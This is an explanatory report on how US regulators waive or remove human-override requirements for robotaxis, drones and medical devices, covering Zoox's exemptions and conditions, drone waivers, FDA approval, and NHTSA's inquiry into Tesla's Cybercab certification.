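# Regulatory exemptions for systems that operate without a human override

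## What is a human override, and how can a regulator waive it?

A human override is a person's ability to take over a machine, stop it, veto an action before it happens or undo it afterwards. Most safety law for vehicles, aircraft and medical equipment developed around machines with such a person nearby, such as a driver, pilot or nurse. Regulators have since let certain cars, drones and medical devices run without part of that ability. In July 2026, US regulators allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge passengers for rides in a car with no steering wheel (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Drones deliver parcels beyond their pilots' sight, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose while the wearer sleeps.

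The same issue now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that work on tasks by using software tools. An interrupt is a command that halts an agent while it is working. A rollback returns the affected systems to their state before the agent acted. Anyone who wants to deploy agents without either can cite the cars, drones and pumps as precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on what regulators gave up in each case, especially whether human control disappeared or passed to someone else.

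### Four kinds of override

One person often holds all four abilities at once, so ordinary talk of "human control" doesn't distinguish them, but each requires something different. Taking over requires a person who can do the machine's job, while stopping it only requires someone who can end the activity. A veto requires the machine to wait for an answer before it acts, and undoing an action requires its effects to be reversible. It helps to know who holds each ability, where they exercise it from, and how quickly it works.

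In an ordinary car, the driver can take over from cruise control or stop the car within a second or so. If the car has no steering wheel or pedals, nobody inside can take over. The hardware and software that drive it, called the automated driving system, work without a human driver. A remote assistant, a person elsewhere who can advise the vehicle but does not steer it, may still be able to stop it and perhaps veto an unusual manoeuvre. That person depends on a data connection and has to notice the problem first. If the system cannot continue driving, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the roadside.

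A drone pilot can override the aircraft by radio from the ground. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot still has the radio link but cannot see the aircraft, and so learns of danger from instruments or other people. If the connection between drone and pilot fails (a lost link), the pilot can no longer take over, stop the drone or veto its actions. The drone then follows whatever the operator programmed before take-off, such as a return to the launch point.

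The insulin pump is unusual because its override is easy to reach but slow to take full effect. It is a closed-loop device, which measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment by itself. The pump reads glucose levels and changes the flow of insulin every few minutes. The wearer gives up the veto over each small adjustment but can suspend delivery in seconds. However, insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and eating sugar counteracts it without removing it.

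So a machine described as having "no human override" usually lacks one or two of the four, or lacks them only in some places.

### How the law comes to require a human

Few laws state that a human must be able to override a machine. The EU's AI Act comes close in its article on human oversight of high-risk systems. Most older rules require a piece of equipment or a qualified person, and the ability to override follows from that requirement.

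US vehicle law is the clearest case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which govern how vehicles must be built and perform. Under *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Brake warning lights must be in clear view of the driver, and engineers measure stopping distance from the moment somebody applies force to the brake control. These provisions require a pedal that a person must press, but they don't establish a human's right to stop the car.

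The same standard also forbids manufacturers from fitting a manual off switch for antilock brakes, which release and reapply pressure to stop the wheels from locking. Regulators decided long before robotaxis that people should not be able to override this automatic system.

The human override in the vehicle standards looks more like a by-product of the hardware than a deliberate policy of keeping humans in charge. NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that many standards specified hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. The standards require a brake pedal, but the agency confirmed to Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal. Perhaps nobody thought such a rule necessary, since a car without an accelerator would not have sold.

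US drone rules, by contrast, come close to stating the duty outright. Part 107, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued for small drones in 2016, makes one person the "remote pilot in command" of each flight. Under the eCFR's *Remote pilot in command*, that pilot "must have the ability to direct" the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. Automation does not remove this duty. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, call a control link an inherent requirement for safe operation even when the whole flight is preprogrammed, because the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid a collision or give way. European drone law, however, has a category called autonomous operations for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene.

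The American rule on directing the aircraft sets no time limit for the pilot to act. A neighbouring section, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*, is stricter. When an uncertified person is at the controls, the supervising pilot must be able to "immediately take direct control". The FAA's strictest override rule for small drones therefore protects against a human beginner, and no equally explicit deadline applies to software. The FAA did expect overrides to fail sometimes, since the pilot must also ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard after a loss of control "for any reason".

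### Exemptions for vehicles

A company can lawfully operate without an override by five routes:

- an exemption, a regulator's permission for a named applicant not to meet a rule that would otherwise apply, usually on conditions and for a limited time;
- a waiver, which is an exemption from an operating rule and the usual word in US drone law;
- an approval, meaning permission to market a product after review, where the regulator had no rule to set aside;
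- a rewritten rule, which changes the requirement for everybody;
- a claim that the rule does not apply to the product in the first place.

Usage does not always follow these definitions. For example, the U.S. Code's trucking provisions reserve "waiver" for relief that lasts up to three months, applies to unique events, and is likely to keep safety at least as high as it would be without the waiver.

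The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from building for sale, selling or importing a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard, unless an exception covers it. The main exception for companies that want to sell is 49 U.S.C. 30113, *General exemptions*. It lets the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA, exempt vehicles temporarily. NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the safety law, and that the applicant meets one of four grounds.

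| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on size | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, despite good-faith efforts to comply | Total production of no more than 10,000 vehicles in the latest production year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would ease development or field evaluation of a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 exempt vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
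| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would ease development or field evaluation without unreasonably lowering safety | The same 2,500 | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles | The same 2,500 | 2 years |

Zoox applied on the last ground, according to NHTSA's Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). That ground suits a car without controls because it compares whole vehicles. A manufacturer can leave out the brake pedal and argue that the car makes up for the lost safety elsewhere. The safety-feature ground does not allow this, because the feature itself has to match the standard it replaces. The hardship ground involves no safety comparison, but a company that deliberately left out the pedal would have trouble showing that it had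 tried in good faith to comply.

Much then depends on the phrase "overall safety level", which Congress did not define. The section defines only "low-emission motor vehicle". The applicant has to supply a detailed analysis, and NHTSA has to judge it. The test gives no special weight to the loss of a human override, which is assessed together with other safety features such as seat belts and headlamps. A regulator who thought an override mattered for its own sake would have to account for that in the public-interest finding or in the conditions.

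The Secretary may set any conditions the Secretary "considers appropriate". In the Zoox notice, NHTSA interpreted this to include terms that last for a vehicle's whole useful life and operating terms that the agency can change later by public letter. Lifetime terms matter because the two-year limit applies to building and selling cars, not to how long each car may stay on the road. At 2,500 vehicles a year, one exemption covers at most 5,000 before the company has to reapply. NHTSA must also invite public comment on each application and publish its reasons for any grant, and each exempt car carries a permanent label listing the standards it is exempt from.

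Section 30114 is far looser. It lets the Secretary exempt a vehicle for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display, on whatever terms the Secretary decides are necessary. The U.S. Code sets no cap or expiry date for these exemptions and requires no safety comparison or comment period. A separate provision in the section limits small manufacturers to 325 exempt replicas of classic cars a year. According to the law firm Sidley, the exemption does not cover sale or lease, and NHTSA has begun granting it to domestic autonomous-vehicle companies while it is still writing the rule that would formally open the programme to them.

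### Waivers for drones

The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* describes a drone waiver as a document approving certain operations outside the limits of a regulation, for pilots who show they can fly safely by other methods. Under the eCFR's *Waiver policy and requirements*, the applicant must fully describe and justify the proposed operation, and the FAA must find that it "can safely be conducted" under the terms of the waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets the FAA add limitations and requires the holder to obey every condition in the certificate.

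A carmaker has to match the safety of vehicles already on sale, but a drone operator has no such benchmark for "safely" and has to satisfy the FAA that a particular flight, with particular precautions, is safe enough. The agency therefore has more discretion, and its finding depends closely on the conditions. An operation that would fail the test without a trained observer on the ground may pass with one.

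The FAA can waive only the rules in the eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*, which has ten entries. They include the rules on keeping the drone in sight, flying over people and one person operating several aircraft at once. The list does not include the requirements that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft and that a supervising pilot be able to take control immediately. A waiver can therefore let one pilot fly a dozen drones out of sight, but the pilot must still be able to direct each of them. The FAA has to decide through the safety finding whether one person could do that in practice if all twelve ran into trouble at once.

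The FAA may not waive the line-of-sight rule to let a drone operator carry other people's property for payment, so parcel delivery needs another route, 49 U.S.C. 44807. In that section, Congress told the FAA to take a "risk-based approach" and determine, at a minimum, how drones can operate without creating "a hazard to users of the national airspace system or the public". The FAA must consider size, weight, speed, operational capability, closeness to airports and populated areas, flight over people, flight within or beyond sight, and day or night operation. A human's ability to intervene is not listed separately, though the FAA could consider it under operational capability.

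Section 44807 also lets the FAA waive rules that are not on the Part 107 list, without writing a new rule. The agency may waive applicable parts of Title 14, the federal aviation regulations, "to the extent consistent with aviation safety". On a plain reading, that includes the rule on the pilot's ability to direct the aircraft. Congress has also instructed the agency to use this power to approve low-risk flights beyond visual line of sight, including package delivery. The authority ends on September 30, 2033. Exemptions in force on that day continue for three years past their own end dates, provided the FAA finds no safety risk, and the agency can still amend or rescind them.

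### Approval for medical devices

US device law appears to contain no general override rule, so there is nothing to waive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the U.S. Code, the agency judges this by the people the device is for, the conditions of use on its label, and the probable benefit to health weighed against the probable risk of injury or illness. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) adds the device's reliability and commits the agency to relying only on valid scientific evidence. The general controls, which are the baseline duties on devices, don't include an override rule either. The Code of Federal Regulations lists them as provisions on adulteration, misbranding, registration, banned devices, notification and other remedies, records and reports, and general provisions.

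The FDA can still insist on a stop button, either when it reviews a particular product or through special requirements for a type of device. Because the FDA judges a device under its labelled conditions of use, a manufacturer can also include a human check in those conditions, for example by telling the wearer to confirm a reading before acting on it. A later version that drops the instruction needs evidence that it works without the check. In that sense, removing the override from a medical device depends on evidence from the start, whereas for cars and drones a regulator must first waive a rule.

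Unlike the other tests, the device test lets a regulator weigh the harm a device causes against the harm it prevents. A pump that sometimes gives too much insulin can still pass if it prevents more harm than it causes. Zoox's ground requires equal safety as well as a public-interest finding, and the finding cannot make up for a safety shortfall. One reason to accept this difference is that a patient who bears the risk of a pump also gets the benefit, while a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi may get nothing from it. Anyone who uses the medical cases as a precedent for another technology would need to say whether the people it puts at risk also benefit from it.

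### Rewriting the rule, or claiming that it does not apply

An exemption has a named holder, a cap, an end date and conditions, none of which a rewritten rule has unless the regulator includes them. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency wrote that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once this and similar proposals on gear selection, windscreens and tyre labels are complete. Stopping-distance requirements would stay, as would NHTSA's power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. But NHTSA uses that power mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas an exemption lets it set terms beforehand.

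The brake proposal also shows how hard it can be to tell whether control has moved or disappeared. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the car's on-board systems would have to control the brakes, so a design that relied only on outside braking signals, such as those from a remote operator, would not qualify. NHTSA told Jalopnik (*NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*) that it expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to direct the car to stop. It did not propose to require one, and it argued that manual controls within a passenger's reach could be dangerous if misused. If manufacturers do provide a way, passengers will ask the software to stop the car instead of pressing a pedal, but a car that gives them no way to stop it would also comply.

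The remaining route needs no decision from the regulator. Under self-certification, US carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and nobody approves the vehicles beforehand. Section 30115 of the U.S. Code requires manufacturers to certify compliance with "applicable" standards, a term open to interpretation. A company might conclude that a standard covers only vehicles with a driver's seat, or that an unusual design satisfies its text. It can then certify the vehicle and start selling it, and NHTSA has to find out and object. However, a company may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

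How well the argument works depends on the wording of each standard. It looks weak for brakes because the standard, as it stood in August 2026, explicitly requires a foot control and covers passenger cars without distinguishing between those with and without a driver. A company needs no argument to leave out the accelerator pedal, because no standard requires one.

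## What did US regulators demand of robotaxis built without a steering wheel or pedals?

The first self-driving vehicle to receive a general exemption from US safety standards was a delivery pod called the R2X, and the exemption had little to do with its missing controls. The robotics company Nuro designed the pod to carry only cargo, at no more than 25 mph. That made it a low-speed vehicle, a class NHTSA created in 1998 for vehicles the size of golf carts, which have to meet only one main federal standard. According to NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), that standard does not require controls for a human driver. Nuro needed relief from rules on mirrors, windscreen glass and how long a reversing-camera image may stay on the screen. These rules protect people inside a vehicle or help them see out, and the R2X carried no people.

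NHTSA allowed Nuro up to 2,500 pods in any 12 months from February 2020 to February 2022, on terms that applied for each pod's working life. Nuro had to report any crash within 24 hours and send detailed data within the following week. Every 90 days it had to report the miles its pods had driven, changes to their software and every time a remote operator took over. It had to keep ownership and control of every pod. It had to be able to issue a "stop order" that would take all the pods out of service safely, as quickly as possible, if Nuro or NHTSA found an unreasonable or unforeseen risk. After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, Nuro had to immediately halt the whole fleet and get NHTSA's approval before restarting it.

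The driver of an ordinary car can stop only that car, so ordinary driving has no equivalent of the stop order. The terms were less strict about individual vehicles. A remote operator could take over the driving of an R2X, and NHTSA understood this to be a fallback safety feature, but it did not require Nuro to keep an operator on duty.

NHTSA also gained experience through the looser research and demonstration exemptions of section 30114. According to a later permission letter (NHTSA, 2025), the agency exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states from 2016 through 2024. Most of these projects must have been very small, and the count does not separate vehicles without manual controls from the rest. For historical reasons, the agency had offered these exemptions only for vehicles built abroad, so a company that built its robotaxis in the United States could not get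 one.

### Zoox's demonstration exemption

Zoox built a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car carries passengers at ordinary city speeds, so the full set of passenger-car standards applies to it. Zoox certified that the car met them, NHTSA opened an investigation, and by 2025 the two sides still disagreed. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the car in good faith but asked for an exemption "in order to resolve this matter". It also expected to keep running the cars on public roads while NHTSA considered the request.

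NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption on August 4, 2025, two months after the company asked for it. The agency announced it as the first such exemption for American-built automated vehicles. On the same day, it closed its investigation of Zoox, after making the company cover or remove every statement that the car complied with all applicable standards.

The permission letter contains 28 conditions, many of which limit where, when and how the cars could run. The permission lasted one year and covered only the cars on an attached list, so Zoox had to ask again before adding another car of the same model. NHTSA allowed the cars only on approved routes and areas, on roads with posted limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, California, 25 mph in San Francisco, and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox had also named Austin and Miami as later destinations, but the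 letter did not cover them.

The cars could not operate in any location in heavy rain, snow, hail or thick fog, in winds above 25 mph, or on roads that were icy, flooded or hidden under sand or leaves. A car could briefly depart from its route or conditions if it had to react safely to a sudden emergency. Zoox needed NHTSA's permission for any other change in how the cars operated, including new capabilities, and had to give the agency at least 45 days to reply. Software updates were acceptable if they kept at least the same level of functionality.

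NHTSA also barred fares, subscriptions, and any sale or transfer of the cars. Zoox had argued in its request that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, though it did not plan to collect fares during the demonstration.

The fleet could grow only in stages. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had submitted a report on one full month of operation, supplied certain performance figures for August, and met NHTSA to discuss them. It then had to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback. The published condition sets no crash rate or other result that Zoox had to achieve before adding cars, and it did not require NHTSA to approve the results before the cap lifted. NHTSA could still have stepped in if the first month had gone badly, since it kept the right to modify, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

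Passengers had to be told before boarding that the car was an exempt demonstration vehicle, which gave them a real chance to refuse the risk. Labels inside and outside the car had to repeat the warning. Every seat needed a belt. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed someone over 18 with them. NHTSA accepted a plan to inform pedestrians and other drivers through press releases, FAQs and community outreach, so somebody crossing the street in Las Vegas probably did not know about the risk.

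### Who could stop or drive the car

The seventh condition is the most important for human override. Zoox could operate its cars only while a trained remote assistant was on duty and, "at all times", attentive and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox had to employ the assistants itself, train them and monitor their work. Passengers could speak to the remote centre at any time. An assistant could also sound the horn, which had to be audible from 200 feet away.

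This is stricter than Nuro's terms, which required the company to be able to stop its fleet but did not require anyone to watch each pod. The public cannot tell how strict it is in practice, because NHTSA redacted all of condition 8 and the operating limits for remote operations, which Zoox had claimed as confidential business information. An assistant supervising three cars can watch each one much more closely than an assistant supervising fifty. If NHTSA limited how many cars one assistant could supervise, or how quickly an assistant had to respond, it did so in the redacted text.

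The safeguard also depends on a working connection. Zoox had to report every loss of contact with its operations centre that lasted longer than 15 seconds. At 45 mph a car travels about 300 metres in that time. Losing contact did not itself breach the conditions, and no published condition required the car to stop when it happened. NHTSA evidently accepted that the remote stop would sometimes be unavailable and that the software would have to operate the car without that backup.

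Remote driving, unlike remote stopping, was allowed only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning a car, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". A remote employee could not routinely take the controls in traffic to avoid a collision. There are practical reasons for caution, since the employee would have to understand the scene through cameras and steer over a data link. But a car that stops in a live lane is a hazard, so NHTSA required that staff be able to move each car out of the way, in automated or manual mode, and that field crews always be available to go to it. A person could therefore still take over, but might have to drive across town to reach the car first.

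### What Zoox had to report

NHTSA asked for much more information than it would get about an ordinary car. The main duties in the 2025 letter were these:

| What Zoox had to report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes, contacts that risked damage or injury, and any other injury | One business day |
| Traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, cars that crews had to recover from a lane, and cars stuck in a lane for more than two minutes | Five business days |
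| Crashes or injuries abroad involving a substantially similar Zoox vehicle | 72 hours |
| Unplanned shutdowns of the driving system, unplanned human help, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, long connection losses, and very hard braking or acceleration | Monthly |
| Miles driven by each car | Monthly |
| Whether each car is still in use on public roads | Yearly |

Zoox had to keep video of every event in the monthly reports for at least four months. It also had to give NHTSA copies of the safety reports it sent to state and local authorities, and let the agency inspect the cars on request.

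The monthly category is the most useful for judging how much the cars relied on people. "Unplanned input" included any confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant at a time or place that Zoox had not planned before the trip. Dividing those reports by the mileage would give a rough rate of human help, and the trend would show whether the software was coming to need less of it. The reports went to NHTSA, but no published condition required NHTSA or Zoox to release them, so outside researchers would need some other way to get the data.

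Unless Zoox obtained new permission, it had 15 days after the year ended to prove that it had exported or destroyed the demonstration cars, or would keep them off public roads.

### The commercial exemption

NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption four days before the letter expired. Zoox had applied in August 2025, and the public filed 120 comments before the decision. The exemption, granted on the basis of equal overall safety, runs from July 31, 2026 through July 31, 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that paid service would begin in Las Vegas the following week, and Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* gave August 10 as the earliest date.

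The exemption covers parts of eight standards:

- windscreen defrosting (No. 103)
- windscreen wiping and washing (No. 104)
- lamps and reflectors (No. 108)
- rear visibility (No. 111)
- brakes (No. 135)
- protection of occupants from hitting the interior (No. 201)
- window glass (No. 205)
- occupant crash protection (No. 208)

Most of the eight standards concern visibility from the car, its visibility to others, or protection in a crash. None is a steering standard, although most headlines were about the missing steering wheel. Of the eight, the brake standard most directly gives a person inside the car some control over its movement.

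Some of the rules for commercial service resemble those for the demonstration. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that Zoox cannot sell the cars to the public, must publish maps of where it operates and must keep all its remote operators in the United States. The last rule puts everyone who might have to stop a car under the jurisdiction of American regulators and courts. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

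The main new feature is what NHTSA calls an enhanced oversight condition. The agency will issue Operational Authorizations, which it may update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. The exemption allows the car to have no brake pedal, and the authorizations govern how Zoox may use it.

That flexibility makes up for a power the agency gave up. NHTSA could withdraw the demonstration permission at its own discretion, but to end a general exemption for a breach of its terms, it has to determine that the exemption is no longer in the public interest, as it explained in the Nuro decision. A company with thousands of cars and paying customers would presumably contest that finding. By changing an authorization, NHTSA can slow the company down without first deciding whether to shut it down. It can also loosen the limits quietly, so the value of the condition will depend on what evidence the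 agency asks for before each expansion.

### How NHTSA judges a car without a brake pedal

Zoox left out the brake pedal because it designed the car never to have a human driver. To judge "equal safety", NHTSA had to decide whether the car was at least as safe without the pedal.

That decision requires a vehicle to compare the car with. For Nuro, NHTSA compared two nearly identical versions of the same pod, only one of which met the standard. Both used the same driving system, so any software fault would be present in both and would not affect the comparison. The same method would compare Zoox's car with a hypothetical version that has a pedal but still drives itself.

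A brake pedal lets a driver's foot work the brakes, which have to stop the car within a certain distance. If software can send the braking command and the car stops at least as quickly, braking is no less safe without the pedal. The agency therefore has to compare stopping performance, and its June 2026 brake proposal follows the same reasoning. In its reply to the certification investigation, Zoox claimed shorter stopping distances for its car. Morrison told reporters that the car's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle".

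A stopping test measures how well a car stops after the brakes are applied, but not whether the software applies them at the right moment. Two cars travelling at 45 mph might both be able to stop within about 25 metres of the braking command. If one detects a pedestrian a second later than the other, it needs about 20 metres more to stop, which makes it much more dangerous even though its brakes are equally good.

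No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. The agency said so in the Nuro decision, and in July 2026 it was still working on the first requirements. Morrison seemed to recognise the gap when, right after praising the car's equipment, he added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". Because the equal-safety finding covers the equipment and not the driving, regulators have to use the reports and Operational Authorizations to oversee how the cars drive.

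In an emergency, a passenger in the hypothetical car with a brake pedal could press it, an option the robotaxi removes even if its brakes are perfect. The R2X did not raise this problem because it carried no people. NHTSA could argue that a pedal within a passenger's reach is itself a danger, as it did in the brake proposal, or that other features make up for the loss. Both arguments may be right, but they rest on judgments about how passengers behave, which a braking test cannot settle.

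### Should driving ability count?

Critics of the Nuro application thought the comparison overlooked the human driver's role. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that federal standards often contain "an implicit human operator bias". A rule that requires mirrors, for example, is written for a driver who looks in them and reacts. The group argued that before a company leaves out the mirrors, it should have to show that its software replaces both the mirrors and the driver's senses, responses and judgment. State motor-vehicle administrators, professional engineers and another safety group also complained that Nuro had supplied too little information about its driving system.

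The same argument is stronger for brakes. A rule that requires a foot-operated brake is based on the assumption that a driver is watching the road, so removing the pedal is harmless only if the software takes over watching the road as well as braking.

NHTSA replied that neither the statute nor its regulations require it to determine "the absolute level of safety" of a vehicle. It had to judge whether the exempt R2X was as safe as a compliant one, and both would have had the same driving system. Companies may put any feature on a vehicle that meets the standards and has no defect posing an unreasonable risk. Nuro could have built a pod with mirrors and used the same software to drive it without asking permission, so refusing the exemption would not have kept the software off the road.

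When the Center for Auto Safety asked for an emergency release inside the R2X's cargo compartment, NHTSA answered that it had no legal basis to impose an additional safety standard on the vehicle, either before granting the exemption or as one of its terms. NHTSA did consider itself free to demand crash data, cybersecurity measures or a fleet-wide stop order, because the law lets it set terms that go beyond the narrow safety comparison.

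NHTSA treated automated driving unevenly in granting Nuro's exemption. It counted the possible benefits, including fewer crashes caused by human error, when it found that the exemption served the public interest, but it did not count the quality of Nuro's automated driving when it made the safety finding. Doubts about the software could therefore affect only the exemption's terms.

The reply is also less convincing for Zoox than for Nuro. A low-speed pod can comply without driving controls, so the compliant and exempt versions of Nuro's R2X differed very little. A compliant passenger car needs a brake pedal, which somebody on board can use. NHTSA wrote in 2020 that it might consider the competence of the driving system relevant if a company sought relief from many more requirements than Nuro had, and Zoox sought relief from parts of eight standards. However, a robotaxi with a pedal can still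 carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as Waymo's do, and the pedal then helps only if a passenger would use it well. The agency's method is still defensible, but it needs more justification for Zoox than it did for Nuro's delivery pod.

The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that supported Zoox, told NHTSA that rules on pedals, mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption about human drivers, and that regulators should instead ask whether a design produces equal or better safety outcomes. Those outcomes depend heavily on how well the software drives, so applying R Street's principle would require the same evidence that the Center for Auto Safety wanted. NHTSA's comparison of two versions of one vehicle does not provide that evidence.

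Transport unions objected to the use of exemptions. In *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, warned against "governing by exemption" and asked for enforceable standards for automated vehicles. It worried about hackers, vague operating limits and passengers trapped inside after a system failure. If NHTSA did grant the exemption, the federation wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its cars, get approval before changing where and when they run, and report remote interventions and connection failures. The 2025 demonstration letter already contained versions of all three conditions, so there was less disagreement about conditions than about whether to use exemptions.

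### The 2026 changes to the exemption process

NHTSA announced the Zoox decision as part of a larger package. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency will help fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up the first performance standards for automated driving. If the consortium started in July 2026, it would end a year after Zoox's exemption, so Zoox could build its full 5,000 cars before the consortium finishes.

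An interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual prior comment period, lets the administrator extend a commercial exemption to vehicles that a company built before receiving it. This probably mattered to Zoox immediately, because the company planned to charge for rides within days of the grant, presumably in cars it already had. The demonstration letter would otherwise have required it to take those cars off the road. The change also gives companies less reason to wait for an exemption before building vehicles.

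NHTSA is also revising its guidance on exemption applications and, for the first time since 2017, its technical guidance on automated vehicles. The new technical guidance will cover remote assistance, dealings with emergency services and what a vehicle should do after a crash. The agency is also reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver. Robomart wants an exemption from parts of the same standard as Nuro did, so the agency probably won't have to revisit the brake-pedal question in this case. NHTSA plans to invite public comment after an initial evaluation.

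### Where the driver's control went

Nobody inside a Zoox car can steer it or press a brake pedal, and the remote assistant does not fully replace that control. The assistant may be watching other cars when the problem starts, and can tell the car to stop but cannot steer it around a cyclist. If a danger develops in two seconds, the software has to handle it without human help.

The remote stop is more useful for slower problems, such as a car heading into a flooded street or blocking a fire engine. Assistants can also confirm or guide a manoeuvre when the software needs help, which gives them something like a veto in unusual situations. But the software usually has to recognise that the situation is unusual, so a human may never see a mistake that it makes with high confidence.

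Zoox and NHTSA gained a form of control that they do not have over ordinary cars. Because Zoox owns the whole fleet, it can withdraw every car after one bad incident, and NHTSA can change the operating terms or end the exemption. These measures take hours or days, so they protect pedestrians better from a repeat of an incident than from the first one. They also depend on Zoox keeping the cars, which is why the ban on selling them matters so much. A private owner in another city would have no remote assistant on duty and would not have to report when the connection failed.

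## Can a car without human controls be legal without an exemption?

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had no exemption for the car and told NHTSA that the car complies with every applicable safety standard. If Tesla is right, it can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, without the kind of limits that NHTSA placed on Zoox. A carmaker could also avoid those limits if NHTSA rewrote the standards or a legislature passed a permanent law for driverless vehicles, though such a law can impose its own conditions.

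### Zoox tried self-certification first

Zoox made the same claim in 2022. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the company said it had designed its robotaxi to meet the existing rules without exemptions or regulatory changes. After a standoff of about two years with NHTSA, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. Zoox withdrew its claim, as Roy reported for Reuters, so no court decided whether it was sound.

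Certifying the car still let Zoox run cars on public roads without obeying any exemption terms until the demonstration exemption of August 2025, though it did not charge passengers.

### Tesla's claim for the Cybercab

NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla, numbered AQ26002, on the day the service began, to examine the process and technical data behind the company's certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimated that the query covers 1,000 vehicles. Far fewer were in service. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026) reported that Tesla had added 45 Cybercabs to its authorised fleet in Texas.

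The agency wants to know how far the certification "depended on determinations that certain FMVSS are inapplicable". If Tesla decided that a rule written for drivers does not apply to a car without a driver, it could leave out the equipment the rule requires and still certify the car.

On September 10, NHTSA followed up with a special order containing 21 requests. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, Tesla had to identify each requirement it had judged inapplicable and fully justify each decision. It also had to hand over any information indicating that the car fails a standard, even from tests Tesla considered invalid.

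In several requests, NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. This may be why the agency described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls when it opened the inquiry. A carmaker that installed a pedal to comply and removed it before carrying passengers would face a separate federal ban on making required safety equipment inoperative. The requests do not show that Tesla did this.

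NHTSA also quoted the rule that service brakes must have a foot control, and reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify that a car without one complies. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the agency also asked about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel rotates.

Tesla had until September 30 to answer under oath. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla replied, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." A week before the October 30 deadline, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation.

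### How strong is Tesla's position?

Stan (2026) points out in *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* that the dispute is over whether self-certification covers a vehicle that lacks controls the standards specify. Some standards already allow for such vehicles. In 2022 NHTSA updated 13 crash-protection standards, partly to account for vehicles without a human driver, so Tesla could reasonably claim to meet those without fitting a steering wheel.

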